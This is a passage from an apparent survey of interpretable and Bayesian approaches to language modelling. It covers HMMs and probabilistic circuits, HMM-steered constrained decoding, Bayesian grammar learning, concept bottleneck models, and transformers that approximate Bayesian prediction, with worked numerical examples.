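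They tested the result on text8, which is Wikipedia text reduced to lower-case letters and spaces, and on the One Billion Word Benchmark. The neural models in the comparison are diffusion models, which turn noise into text over many steps. Researchers can report only an upper limit on the loss of these models.

| Model | text8, bits per character | One Billion Word, perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| HMM with a full transition table | 1.69 | 320.8 |
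| HMM with Monarch matrices | 1.57 | 190.3 |
| D3PM (neural diffusion) | at most 1.61 | at most 137.9 |
| SEDD (neural diffusion) | at most 1.47 | at most 40.2 |

On text8, the Monarch model had 524,288 states, sixteen times as many as the ordinary HMM. It came close to the diffusion models and generated 256 characters in 0.017 seconds, compared with 3.6 seconds for D3PM. On the news text, it used at least 2.2 more bits per token than SEDD. The news results use a vocabulary of 8,192 word pieces, so they are not comparable with the Kneser–Ney model's perplexity of 67.6 on whole words.

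The advantage of Monarch matrices may depend on the task. When Yidou-Weng and colleagues trained HMMs on text from GPT-2 large, a Monarch model with 16,384 states was not significantly better than an ordinary HMM with 1,024 states that used a similar amount of computation.

### Why transformers predict better

*The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares small circuits with small transformers and finds two weaknesses in the circuits.

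First, a circuit's prediction is a weighted average of its states' predictions. In the two-state example, no context can give "left" a probability above 0.2, because neither state does. A token can get a probability above one half only if at least one state gives it a probability that high, and each state can do this for only one token. An HMM with 128 states can therefore give a probability above one half to at most 128 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. A transformer adds up scores and then takes exponentials, so several pieces of weak evidence can combine into a confident prediction, as they do in PAQ's logistic mixing.

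Zhao and colleagues tested this explanation by giving an HMM a transformer's type of output, which lowered its loss, and giving a transformer an HMM's type of output, which raised its loss. On the Penn Treebank, the altered HMM did about as well as a two-layer transformer, but on a larger sample of Wikipedia text the transformer did better. The altered HMM is also no longer a probabilistic circuit, so it loses the guarantee of exact marginals.

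The other weakness is that the usual circuits fix in advance which positions they combine, while a transformer's attention chooses them for each text. Zhao and colleagues made two artificial datasets, one in which tokens repeated nearby tokens and one in which they repeated distant ones. A circuit whose layout suited the dataset had a loss of about 3.15 nats per token, close to the transformer's 3.02, but a circuit with the wrong layout had a loss of about 6.29.

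It is less clear how much this matters for real text. When Zhao and colleagues restricted a transformer to fixed connections, its loss on the Penn Treebank rose by only 0.01 to 0.05 nats. Combining circuits with different layouts helped on artificial data but made almost no difference on the Penn Treebank, which they attribute to the difficulty of training such combinations.

### Steering a neural model

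Circuits are more useful as helpers for neural language models. Suppose a sentence has to contain the word "steep". A language model can predict the next token, but it can't efficiently calculate the chance that "steep" will appear later, because that means adding up over every possible continuation. An HMM can do this exactly. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a token given the constraint is proportional to

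(the language model's probability of the token) × (the probability of meeting the constraint after that token).

If the language model gives "closed" a probability of 0.3 and "very" 0.1 after "the bank was", and the HMM puts the chance of a later "steep" at 0.01 after "closed" and 0.2 after "very", the products are 0.003 for "closed" and 0.02 for "very". With no other candidates, "very" then has a probability of 87%.

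*Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) describes GeLaTo, a system that uses an HMM to steer GPT-2. The HMM has 4,096 states and was trained on text sampled from GPT-2 large. On a test that requires a sentence containing three to five given concepts, every sentence GeLaTo produced contained all of them. NADO, which trains a neural network to do the steering, succeeded 88.8% of the time. GeLaTo's sentences improved as the HMM's predictions came closer to GPT-2's.

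Its successor, Ctrl-G, works with any constraint that can be checked by a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads tokens one by one, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the text at the end. In *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) combined a 7-billion-parameter neural model with a 32,768-state HMM. They asked for story passages with required phrases, a required length, or both, and had people rate the writing from 1 to 5. A passage counted as satisfactory if it met the constraints and scored above 3.

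| Task | GPT-4, satisfactory | Ctrl-G, satisfactory | GPT-4, average quality | Ctrl-G, average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a story | 56% | 92% | 4.40 | 4.08 |
| Filling a gap in a story | 24% | 79% | 3.44 | 3.67 |

Ctrl-G met the constraints every time. GPT-4, which received them only as written instructions, wrote better continuations but often broke the rules.

The HMM's calculation is exact for the HMM but only approximates what the language model would do. Zhang and colleagues call the HMM a "white-box approximation" of the language model, but it has about 2 billion parameters, fitted by maximum likelihood, and its states have no names.

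Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) get the guarantee from the automaton alone in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*. Common software for structured output blocks only tokens that break a rule immediately, so a model can keep opening brackets until it has no room left to close them. Dang and colleagues work backwards from the last position to find which tokens still leave room for a valid ending. An HMM then adds an estimate of how likely each valid ending is, which helps keep the text natural. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) extends HMM steering to qualities such as style and safety, and *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) extends it to rules that need a stack, such as correctly nested brackets.

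In Yidou-Weng and colleagues' method, the neural model estimates the HMM's current state from the text so far, and the HMM only predicts what follows. This lowered the HMM's perplexity by 10 to 15% on continuations and by 60% on the next token, but generation was 14% slower than with the neural model alone. The better predictions made little difference in a test of avoiding toxic language. Steering with an ordinary HMM reduced GPT-2's average toxicity score from 0.254 to 0.016, and the new method reduced it to 0.015. The memory limit remains, because information about the earlier text still reaches the HMM only through a single hidden state.

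## Bayesian learning of grammars and programs from small samples

The counting models and neural networks described so far need a lot of text to predict well, whereas children learn language from far less. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), current language models typically train on trillions of words. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest in training on little text, allows at most 100 million, which its organisers consider a realistic amount for a child. Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens, roughly 20,000 times as many. Small samples should suit Bayesian models best, because a prior matters most when the data leave many hypotheses open.

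### What a structured prior supplies

Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, has built Bayesian models of human thinking for 25 years. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) argues that people learn quickly because their minds have structure from the start. Infants have internal models of the physical world before they learn language, and even mice have such models. Both update them as evidence comes in. Language models start without this structure and have to learn everything from patterns in text, so he expects them to generalise unreliably beyond their training data.

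One of Tenenbaum's examples is judging whether a stack of blocks will fall. A Bayesian model simulates the next few moments with approximate physics, and its judgements closely match people's. It needs no training on stacks of blocks. The same simulation can answer new questions, such as whether bumping the table would knock off more red blocks or more yellow ones.

Tenenbaum does not offer this as a better way to predict text. The essay credits even small language models with capturing the rules of language, and its proposed systems use a language model to translate words into probabilistic programs. The prototypes are small, and Tenenbaum acknowledges that researchers wrote at least part of the code for each prototype's world model.

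Thomas Griffiths, who wrote a book on Bayesian models of cognition with Tenenbaum and Nick Chater, treats such models as compatible with neural networks. A Bayesian model describes which conclusions a learner draws from limited evidence, and a neural network is a mechanism that could draw them. McCoy and Griffiths (2023) argue in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* that researchers have tied strong initial assumptions to rigid symbolic representations, though the two are separate. Bayesian models usually have both, and neural networks have neither. A learner with strong assumptions and flexible representations might learn from few examples and still cope with real text.

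### Grammars as short programs

In *One model for the learning of language*, Yang and Piantadosi (2022) built a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are computer programs. Each program generates strings of symbols at random. The learner receives a few strings from a formal language (a set of strings defined by a rule) and looks for programs that could have produced them.

A classic example is aⁿbⁿ, the language whose strings are some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. It is a simplified version of nesting in English, where every "if" needs a "then" and one pair can sit inside another. No machine with a fixed number of states can generate exactly this language, so a hidden Markov model cannot either.

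The programs consist of simple building blocks that join strings, take them apart, compare them, flip a weighted coin or call a function. In words, the learner's program for aⁿbⁿ is:

1. Write an a.
2. With probability 2/3, run this whole program again here.
3. Write a b.

It produces ab with probability 1/3, aabb with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, and aaabbb with probability 4/27. The nested runs also give each string a structure like a syntax tree.

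The prior favours short programs because every building block lowers a program's probability. Suppose for simplicity that each block multiplies the probability by 1/16, which adds 4 bits to the program's description length. The program for aⁿbⁿ has 11 blocks, so its description length is 44 bits. A program that produces any string of a's and b's, with a 1/3 chance of stopping after each symbol, has 8 blocks, or 32 bits. A program that always writes ab has 5 blocks. One that chooses at random from a list of ab, aabb and aaabbb has 33, because it has to spell out every string.

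A program's score is its negative log prior probability plus its log loss on the observed strings, and the program with the lowest score is the most probable. The learner now receives ab, aabb and aaabbb in turn.

| Program | Prior cost | Total after ab | Total after aabb | Total after aaabbb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ab | 20 | 20 | impossible | impossible |
| Any string of a's and b's | 32 | 36.2 | 43.5 | 54.0 |
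| aⁿbⁿ | 44 | 45.6 | 47.8 | 50.5 |
| One of three listed strings | 132 | 133.6 | 135.2 | 136.8 |

After one string, the learner's best guess is that the language contains only ab. After two, its best guess is that any string is allowed. After three, its best guess is aⁿbⁿ, which leads the any-string program by 3.5 bits and so is 11 times as probable. The any-string program is simpler, but it assigns probability to strings such as ba that never occur. Each new string with n a's adds 2.6n bits to the lead of aⁿbⁿ, or about 8 bits on average, so a few examples can outweigh a large difference in the prior.

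This calculation also answers an old objection. Gold proved in 1967 that for some classes of languages, including quite simple ones, a learner who sees only correct examples cannot always identify the right language, because no correct example contradicts a rule that permits too much. A Bayesian learner doesn't need a contradiction, because such a rule gives the observed strings less probability. But this argument assumes that the examples are a random sample from the language, while Gold allowed for the most misleading examples possible.

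The hard part is finding good programs among infinitely many. Yang and Piantadosi used a sampling method that proposes random changes to a program and tends to move towards programs with a higher posterior probability. They also gave partial credit for strings that were nearly right, so that the search could improve a program one piece at a time. For example, a program that produces aaa gives aaab a small probability instead of zero, as if noise had altered the end of the string.

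### What the program learner achieved

Yang and Piantadosi tested their learner on 74 formal languages. It succeeded on almost all of them, often from fewer than ten strings. It learned aⁿbⁿcⁿ almost perfectly from about ten strings, whereas memorising examples would have taken about 100,000 strings to do as well. It also learned the infinite language {a, aa, aaa, …} more easily than the finite language {a, aa, aaa}, because the infinite language has a shorter program.

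The search took between one minute and seven days per language. A few languages were too hard, such as the one with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in any order, which is difficult to express with these building blocks.

The test closest to English used a textbook grammar with noun phrases, prepositional phrases and embedded clauses. Its six symbols stand for parts of speech rather than individual words, so "The delightful accordionist by the old cafe knew that music heals" becomes "d a n p d a n v t n v". The learner came close to this grammar after a few hundred sentences, but the search ran for seven days on 90 parallel threads. Yang and Piantadosi say it is unclear how to extend such models to a vocabulary of thousands of words.

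Their measure of success was also lenient. For most languages, it compared the 25 most probable strings from each program with the 25 most frequent strings in the data. Kodner, Caplan and Yang, in *Another model not for the learning of language*, object that this tests the learner on its own training data and ignores rare strings. They trained a trigram model on the data for ten languages, most of them from research on how people learn artificial languages. The trigram model sometimes scored better than the Bayesian learner, although linguists have long known that trigrams are inadequate for human language. They add that the Bayesian learner failed in seven days to learn a 35-sentence fragment of English covering auxiliary verbs, as in "Judy may have been being given bread".

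This criticism seriously weakens the results for those ten languages. It matters less for aⁿbⁿ, because anyone can read the learned program and check that it is correct for every n, whatever the test measured.

Other Bayesian work has used real language. Perfors and colleagues compared seven grammars on a small amount of speech to children, and found that this was enough data to infer that English has a hierarchical structure. *AI that can learn the patterns of human language* (Zewe, 2022) describes a system from MIT, Cornell and McGill that learns from a small set of examples how words change to express features such as tense, case or gender. Its rules often match those of human experts. Neither group tried to predict the next word of ordinary text.

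### Putting the prior into a neural network

McCoy and Griffiths wanted to use a prior like this on a corpus too large for the program learner. They drew thousands of formal languages from a prior modelled on Yang and Piantadosi's and used them to train an LSTM to learn new languages.

In each round, they copied the network, trained the copy on strings from one language, and tested it on other strings from the same language. They then adjusted the original network's parameters so that a new copy would learn that language better. After 25,000 rounds, this procedure, a form of meta-learning, produced starting parameters from which the network could quickly learn many simple languages.

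They tested the network on 56 of Yang and Piantadosi's languages, none of which they had used for meta-learning. The meta-trained network needed about as few examples as the Bayesian learner, while the same network with random starting parameters needed about ten times as many. The meta-trained network took at most two and a half minutes per language.

McCoy and Griffiths then trained it on 8.5 million words that English-speaking parents had said to their children. These are the perplexities on held-out text from the same source.

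| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Smoothed 5-gram | 24.4 |
| LSTM with random starting parameters | 19.75 |
| Best earlier neural network, a transformer | 19.69 |
| LSTM with meta-learned starting parameters | 19.67 |

The meta-learned initialization improved prediction by 0.006 bits per word. The ordinary LSTM beat the 5-gram by 0.3 bits per word, about fifty times as much. A Pitman–Yor model would probably score close to the 5-gram, since the best n-gram smoothing methods approximate such a model.

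The meta-learned start helped more in some tests with less text. A small network trained on about 270,000 words had a perplexity of 51.2 with it and 57.4 without it, a difference of 0.16 bits per word. But large networks trained on little text gained almost nothing from it. McCoy and Griffiths suggest that a network needs some English text to adapt what it learned from languages with at most ten symbols to a vocabulary of 17,096 words, and that a larger network needs more text to do this.

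Meta-learning helped most clearly with repeated structures. The meta-learned network was usually better at recognising that "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue" is a possible sentence, while "The book was on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue" is not. When McCoy and Griffiths removed such examples from one grammar test, the two networks scored 73.3% and 73.2%.

### Did the network acquire a prior?

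Tarshish and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* that meta-learning did not distill a Bayesian prior into the network. A prior gives a probability to every hypothesis and continues to influence learning as data arrive, whereas meta-learning only provides a starting point for ordinary training.

McCoy and Griffiths trained the network on each formal language for only 6 to 15 passes through the examples. Well and colleagues extended the training of one of the published networks to 55 passes, and it began to memorise the training strings. Its loss on those strings kept falling while its loss on test strings rose, most clearly for languages where few test strings had appeared in training. A learner with a suitable prior should not get worse with more computation on the same data.

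One could reply that stopping early acts like a prior because it keeps the network near its starting point. An earlier mathematical result supports this, but Well and colleagues point out that the result covers only a simple linear model with a bell-shaped prior over its parameters.

They also tested the network on aⁿbⁿ with n up to 1,000. After training on 1,000 strings, none with n above 16, it had a perfect score on the 25 most frequent strings. But it predicted the end of a string correctly only up to n = 38, and training on a hundred times as many strings raised this limit only to 45. Yang and Piantadosi's program works for any n. Its probabilities are exactly right, so its loss of 0.39 bits per symbol is the lowest possible. The network trained on 1,000 strings had a loss of 0.44. An explicitly Bayesian glass-box model predicts better than a neural network here, though on a language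 with only two letters.

*Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) presents evidence for another explanation of the network's success, which is that meta-learning gives networks useful mechanisms, such as counters, rather than a preference for simple languages. Meta-learning on a single well-chosen language could help as much as meta-learning on 5,000. If this explanation is right, even the small improvement on English is poor evidence for the value of a simplicity prior. The network is also a black box, because nobody can read the original assumptions from its starting parameters.

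### The BabyLM Challenge

The BabyLM Challenge compares methods of learning from small amounts of ordinary text. One track allows 10 million words and another 100 million. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces a further track for the 2026 round that covers English, Dutch and Chinese.

The leading systems in the 2025 round were neural networks, none of them explicitly Bayesian. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track was a masked language model, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Its developers changed which words it had to fill in as training progressed. Other strong entries combined filling in hidden words with next-word prediction, or used diffusion.

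*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* reports that new training objectives and network designs tended to give the best results, and that more computation did not always improve performance. Entries beat the organisers' baselines in the 10-million-word track and in a track where a small model could learn from a larger model's feedback.

The conditions only roughly match a child's. A model may go through its text ten times, so one in the larger track can process a billion words. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that only 39% of the text in the first round resembled what children encounter, and that the rest included sources such as Wikipedia.

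The rankings also don't show which model predicts text best. Many of the tests measure grammar or other knowledge, and a masked model has no ordinary next-word loss because it uses the words on both sides of a gap. The Penn Treebank results are more direct evidence. The AWD-LSTM predicted that text far better than the Kneser–Ney 5-gram after training on less than a million words, so neural networks can beat count-based models on far less text than a child hears. Nobody has shown that a learner of grammars or programs would predict better than either kind of model. Yang and Piantadosi report no perplexity on ordinary text, and McCoy and Griffiths say that running their learner on the 8.5 million words would take too much computation.

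### How the defenders respond

Yang and Piantadosi designed their learner to show that a grammar can be learned from a few correct examples without detailed innate knowledge of language. They don't claim that people search for programs the way the learner does, and they describe the search methods as in their infancy. Kodner and colleagues ask what a model of language learning is for if it doesn't explain how people learn. One answer is that it can show learning is possible where others have claimed it isn't, and the results on aⁿbⁿ and similar languages support that more limited conclusion.

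McCoy and Griffiths argue that perplexity on a large corpus is a poor test of a prior, because a prior adds little when the training text already contains most of what a model needs to predict the test text. Their gains were larger with less training text, which fits this explanation. But the explanation also implies that a better prior would help less with predicting ordinary text as the training corpus grew.

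Tenenbaum says that larger experiments would need only a tiny fraction of the money now spent on language models. Tenenbaum also expects AI coding tools to cut the time it takes to program a Bayesian model from weeks to a day or less, which could remove much of the manual work that has kept such models small. But Tenenbaum's designs rely on a neural network to handle language, so their success would not show that a Bayesian grammar can predict text on its own.

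## Bayesian models that use a language model as a component

Tenenbaum's prototypes and some other researchers' systems combine a neural language model, which processes the text or generates hypotheses about it, with an explicit probabilistic model, which evaluates the evidence to produce the decision. The neural model supplies knowledge of word meanings that models based on counts and grammars lacked, and the probabilistic model can stay small enough for a person to read.

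These hybrids usually predict something about a text, such as whether the patient described in a clinical note will return to hospital. They rarely predict the next word, so their scores are not comparable with perplexities.

### Predicting from a few yes-or-no questions

A concept bottleneck model first answers a short list of questions about a text, such as "Does the note mention the patient smoking?", and then predicts a label from the answers alone. The second step is often logistic regression, which gives each question a weight. The model adds a constant to the weights of the questions answered "yes", and the probability of the label is 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s is the total.

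Choosing the questions is the hard part. Earlier methods listed hundreds or thousands of candidates in advance and had a language model answer all of them for every text, which takes a lot of computation and can still miss the important ones. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) introduced BC-LLM, which searches for good questions as it runs. The language model, GPT-4o mini in most of the tests, suggests questions and answers them. Its suggestions also replace a prior, since nobody could write down a probability for every possible question in English.

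BC-LLM starts with a few questions and repeatedly tries to replace one of them:

1. Split the labelled texts at random into two halves.
2. Drop one question, and find the phrases in the first half that best predict the labels alongside the remaining questions.
3. Show these phrases to the language model, which proposes about ten new questions and gives each a probability.
4. Have the language model answer the new questions for every text.
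5. Use the second half to decide whether a new question should replace the old one.

In the simplest version, with one new question at a time, the probability of replacing the old question is

min(1, P(second-half labels with the new question) / P(second-half labels with the old question)).

The program always switches to a question that predicts the second half better, and sometimes to a worse one. Over many steps, it therefore visits each set of questions in proportion to that set's posterior probability. Its final prediction is an average over the sets it visited.

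The split is a compromise. If the language model saw no labels, most of its suggestions would be irrelevant. If it saw all of them and BC-LLM treated its suggestions as draws from the posterior, the formula would accept every suggestion, however poorly it fit the data.

### One patient and two questions about smoking

In one test, Feng and colleagues generated the labels themselves, so they knew the right questions. They gave a weight of 4 each to being unemployed, being retired and drinking alcohol, 5 to recreational drug use, and −4 to smoking "in the present or the past".

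Suppose a note describes a retired teacher who doesn't drink and gave up smoking in 1998. The score is 4 − 4 = 0, so the probability is 50%. If the question were instead whether the patient smokes now, the answer would be "no", the score 4, and the probability 98%.

BC-LLM has to infer which of the two smoking questions is right. Suppose the language model gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 given the first half of the notes. The second half contains three other patients who are retired, don't drink and used to smoke. Two have the label and one doesn't. The two questions have the same answers for everyone else, so only these three patients affect the choice between them.

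| Smoking question | Probability from first half | Probability of the three labels | Posterior | Prediction for the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now or in the past | 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.83 | 50% |
| Now | 0.6 | 0.982 × 0.982 × 0.018 = 0.017 | 0.17 | 98% |

The weighted average is 58%. The sampler reaches the same posterior without calculating it directly. When it holds the "now" question, it switches every time the language model proposes the other one, which is 40% of the time. When it holds the other question, the language model proposes the "now" question 60% of the time and the sampler accepts only 14% of those proposals, so it switches about 8% of the time. It therefore holds the correct question almost five times as long as the "now" question. The real program also re-estimates the weights for each set of questions and draws a new split at every step.

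### What Feng and colleagues proved and measured

Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, BC-LLM settles on the best-predicting set of questions as the number of labelled texts grows, even if the language model's probabilities are poor or inconsistent. But the theorem applies to a sampler that has run long enough to converge, and the experiments used only five rounds, the first of which took the best candidate each time. The set is also best only given the language model's answers, which may be wrong.

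In the test with generated labels, BC-LLM trained on 100 to 800 hospital notes. It predicted better than the other concept bottleneck methods, and with 400 notes it did as well as a model that was given the five correct questions. The test favored BC-LLM because the labels came from exactly the kind of model it searches for.

A harder test used real outcomes from a hospital that already had a model for predicting readmission of heart failure patients from laboratory values and similar records. BC-LLM added four questions about the clinical notes, trained on 1,000 patients and made predictions for another 500. The AUC in the table is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who was readmitted above a random one who wasn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

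| Model | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| BC-LLM | 0.64 | 0.58–0.70 |
| Hospital's existing model | 0.60 | – |
| Language model chooses the questions once | 0.59 | 0.52–0.65 |
| Language model adds questions to fix errors | 0.59 | 0.52–0.66 |
| Word counts | 0.52 | 0.46–0.58 |

The intervals overlap, so the ranking is uncertain. Four clinicians also rated each model's questions for relevance on a scale from 1 to 3. BC-LLM's questions averaged 2.5, and no other model's averaged more than 2.1.

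Neither test on notes included a neural text classifier or a language model that predicted the label directly. The only neural black box in the comparison was a network that classified photographs of birds, and the researchers retrained only its last layer. On the photographs, BC-LLM was right 68.0% of the time and the network 66.4%, again with overlapping intervals. On text, BC-LLM has outperformed other readable models, but nobody knows how much accuracy it loses by reducing a note to a handful of answers.

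### Writing a program for each story

Logistic regression can only add up the answers it is given, but facts often interact. For example, an injury affects later matches but not earlier ones. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a new probabilistic program for each story, a design they call a model synthesis architecture.

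The stories describe sports tournaments. Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, first translates the match results and the questions into code. It then writes out background assumptions in English, such as that stronger athletes tend to try harder, and turns them into a program. A standard algorithm runs the program many times, keeps the runs that agree with the reported results, and computes the answers from those runs.

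In one story, Kay wins a tug-of-war match but pulls a shoulder muscle. The program gives every athlete a 5% chance of such an injury in each match, and multiplies an injured athlete's strength by 0.7 from then on. An athlete with a strength of 60 pulling at 80% effort exerts a force of 48 before the injury and 33.6 after it. Anyone who thinks 0.7 is too low can change it and run the program again.

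Wong and colleagues compared the answers with people's judgements in three experiments. Each story came with eight questions, such as how strong an athlete was or who would win a future match.

| Experiment | Participants | Stories | What the story explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 18 | How strength, effort and results are related |
| 2 | 80 | 18 | Only which factors matter |
| 3 | 20 | 9 | As in experiment 2, plus a new detail invented by another participant |

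The programs' average answers generally matched people's about as well as one half of the participants matched the other half. Llama alone usually matched people less well, with or without step-by-step reasoning. The difference was largest in experiment 3, but the two approaches did about equally well on stories about biathlon. Llama alone tended to adjust its estimates too much after surprising evidence, so a single loss could reverse its assessment of a fast runner.

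These results measure resemblance to people, who may be wrong, and they come from a 2024 language model. Wong and colleagues expect the leading reasoning models to do better on their own and also to write better programs.

### Comparing language models with an exact Bayesian assistant

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a task simple enough to have a correct Bayesian answer. A simulated user picks one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. An assistant sees the choice and has to predict what the same user will choose from other sets of flights. The user's preference for each feature takes one of five values, from −1 to 1. Excluding the user with no preferences, there are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users.

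The Bayesian Assistant, an ordinary program, starts by giving each of 624 possible users the same probability. After every choice, it rules out the users who would have chosen differently. It then recommends the flight that best suits the average preferences of those who remain.

After five choices, the Bayesian Assistant was right 81% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 51%, human participants 47% and GPT-4.1 Mini 42%. Most of the language models barely improved after the first choice.

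Qiu and colleagues then trained three smaller models on example conversations. One version of each learned from the user's actual choices, and another learned from the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including the wrong ones. They call the second method Bayesian teaching.

| Model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 37% | 61% | 76% |
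| Llama 3, 8 billion | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The Assistant's guesses were probably more useful than the correct answers because they showed what a sensible observer would conclude from the evidence so far. The correct answers often depended on preferences that nobody could yet have inferred. The skill also carried over to shopping for real products, a task too open-ended for an exact Bayesian program. Gemma's accuracy at shopping rose from 54% to 73%, although it had trained only on flights.

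With 500 real people as users, the models that had learned from the Bayesian Assistant outperformed it. People sometimes choose a flight that conflicts with their stated preferences, and the Assistant permanently rules out any hypothesis that conflicts with even one choice. The problem is that the Assistant's hypotheses assume people never make mistakes, not that it uses Bayes' rule. A version that allowed for occasional mistakes might do better.

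Bayesian teaching trains a language model to imitate a glass-box model, but the trained model is still a black box. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, recovered approximate beliefs about the user from the middle layers of the trained Gemma. Changing those beliefs had some effect on its recommendations, but more accurate beliefs were not associated with recommendations closer to the Assistant's.

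Qiu and colleagues also tested a hybrid in which the language model rated the user's preferences from 1 to 5 and an ordinary program chose the flight from the ratings. This raised Gemma's accuracy from 37% to 48% before Bayesian teaching, and Gemini's from 51% to 57%. After Bayesian teaching, Gemma was slightly more accurate when it chose the flight itself (76%) than when the program chose (72%).

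### The Glassbox Framework

In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, the statistician Manuele Leonelli (2026) argues that an explicit model should determine the final decision wherever language models affect people's legal rights. Cynthia Rudin had argued that important decisions should use interpretable models, because explanations added to a black box afterwards are unreliable. Leonelli agrees about the explanations but thinks that in many fields an interpretable model can no longer take the language model's place: "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." Leonelli therefore proposes controlling how the language model's output is used.

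In Leonelli's Glassbox Framework, a Bayesian network controls the process. The network is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which variables directly affect others and a table of probabilities for each variable. Experts and officials draw it up in advance. The language model reads a person's file and proposes values for the variables, and the network calculates the outcome. If two values fit together badly, the network prompts the language model to check that part of the file again. A person who disagrees with the decision can challenge a particular variable or arrow.

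The network treats the language model's readings as evidence of limited strength. Suppose the network gives a 10% probability that someone with a regular income is unemployed, and the language model's reading is nine times as likely if the person is unemployed as if they are not. The odds of unemployment then rise from 1:9 to 1:1, a probability of 50%. Treating the reading as certain would raise the probability to 100%.

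Leonelli illustrates the design with an imaginary application for benefits, using illustrative numbers. The language model identifies the applicant as unemployed but leaves their income uncertain. After a second look settles the income question, the network gives a probability of 0.87 that the applicant is eligible. The least certain of the four conditions has a probability of 0.83, so 0.87 would be too high if the law required all four. Leonelli argues for a research programme and does not test whether such a system would make better decisions or whether applicants could use its records to challenge them.

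### Does the opacity come back?

Critics can object that these designs only move the black box to an earlier stage. Every calculation after the language model reads the text may be clear, but nobody can trace why the model decided that a patient was retired. If it missed this in the teacher's note, the prediction would fall from 58% to 10%, and the arithmetic would still look correct. Leonelli accepts the objection and warns that a sound network can draw systematically wrong conclusions if the language model fails to recognise the concepts the network depends on.

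An answer can also contain more information than the question asks for. Feng and colleagues give the example of asking whether a bird has a grey breast. A person would answer 0 for a blue breast, but a model that can give any number might answer 0.2, which unintentionally hints at the species. Even a plain "yes" can mislead. If a language model tends to call every elderly patient retired, BC-LLM may keep the question about retirement because age predicts the label.

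Programs written by language models raise a similar problem. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that between 15% and 47% of the working probabilistic programs that language models wrote from scratch were statistically wrong, and ordinary software tests caught none of them. Wong and colleagues accepted the first program that ran and gave answers. When they read the code, they found that some programs left out an average or ignored the order of events. They could find these errors because the code was readable, but someone had to check it.

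A language model's stated beliefs may differ from the ones it uses to make recommendations. After Bayesian teaching, Qiu and colleagues' version of Qwen recommended the right flight 68% of the time, but choosing flights by its stated ratings of the user's preferences gave the right one only 36% of the time, close to chance.

Defenders can reply that people now have to take much less on trust. A nurse can check in seconds whether a note describes a retired patient, but can't check a readmission risk of 58% without a theory of what causes readmission. The data provide a further check, because BC-LLM tends to drop a question when the language model's answers are too erratic to predict anything. This doesn't catch errors that happen to help prediction, such as confusing age with retirement.

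Better checks can catch some of the remaining errors. Xu and colleagues compared programs' probabilities with how often the predicted events occurred, and repairs based on this comparison worked better than having a language model review the code. Leonelli's network can flag a reading that conflicts with the rest of the file, but not a mistaken reading that is consistent with it. Leonelli says that nobody yet has a sound way to turn a language model's internal probabilities into the strengths of evidence the network needs.

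Designers can limit hidden information by requiring the language model to answer yes or no. Six such answers carry at most six bits about a note, however the model arrived at them. The same limit applies to useful information, so a stricter bottleneck is easier to audit but may predict less accurately. BC-LLM relaxes this limit slightly by letting the language model give a probability when the answer is unclear.

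## Transformers that reproduce exact Bayesian predictions

The hybrids in the previous section add a separate Bayesian calculation to a neural network. Some prediction tasks don't need one, because ordinary training on log loss brings a network close to the exact Bayesian answer, even though nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it. Glass-box methods are therefore not the only ones that can update correctly on evidence.

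### How minimising log loss leads to Bayes' rule

Suppose a network trains on many sequences of coin tosses. Half come from a coin that lands heads 80% of the time and half from one that lands heads 20% of the time, and nothing in the data shows which coin was used. Out of 1,000 sequences, about 500 begin with heads, 400 from the first coin and 100 from the second. The second toss is also heads in about 320 of the 400 and 20 of the 100, for a total of 340 of the 500, or 68%.

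If the network gives a second head the probability q, its average loss at this point is

−0.68 log₂ q − 0.32 log₂(1 − q),

which is lowest when q = 0.68. Bayes' rule gives the same number. After one head, the first coin has a posterior probability of 0.8, and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A network that predicted heads with probability 0.8, as if it were certain of the coin, would lose 0.06 bits more on average.

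The argument works for any kind of sequence. Let p(y | c) be how often symbol y follows context c in the training distribution, and q(y | c) the network's probability. The average loss after c is

−Σ p(y | c) log₂ q(y | c) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

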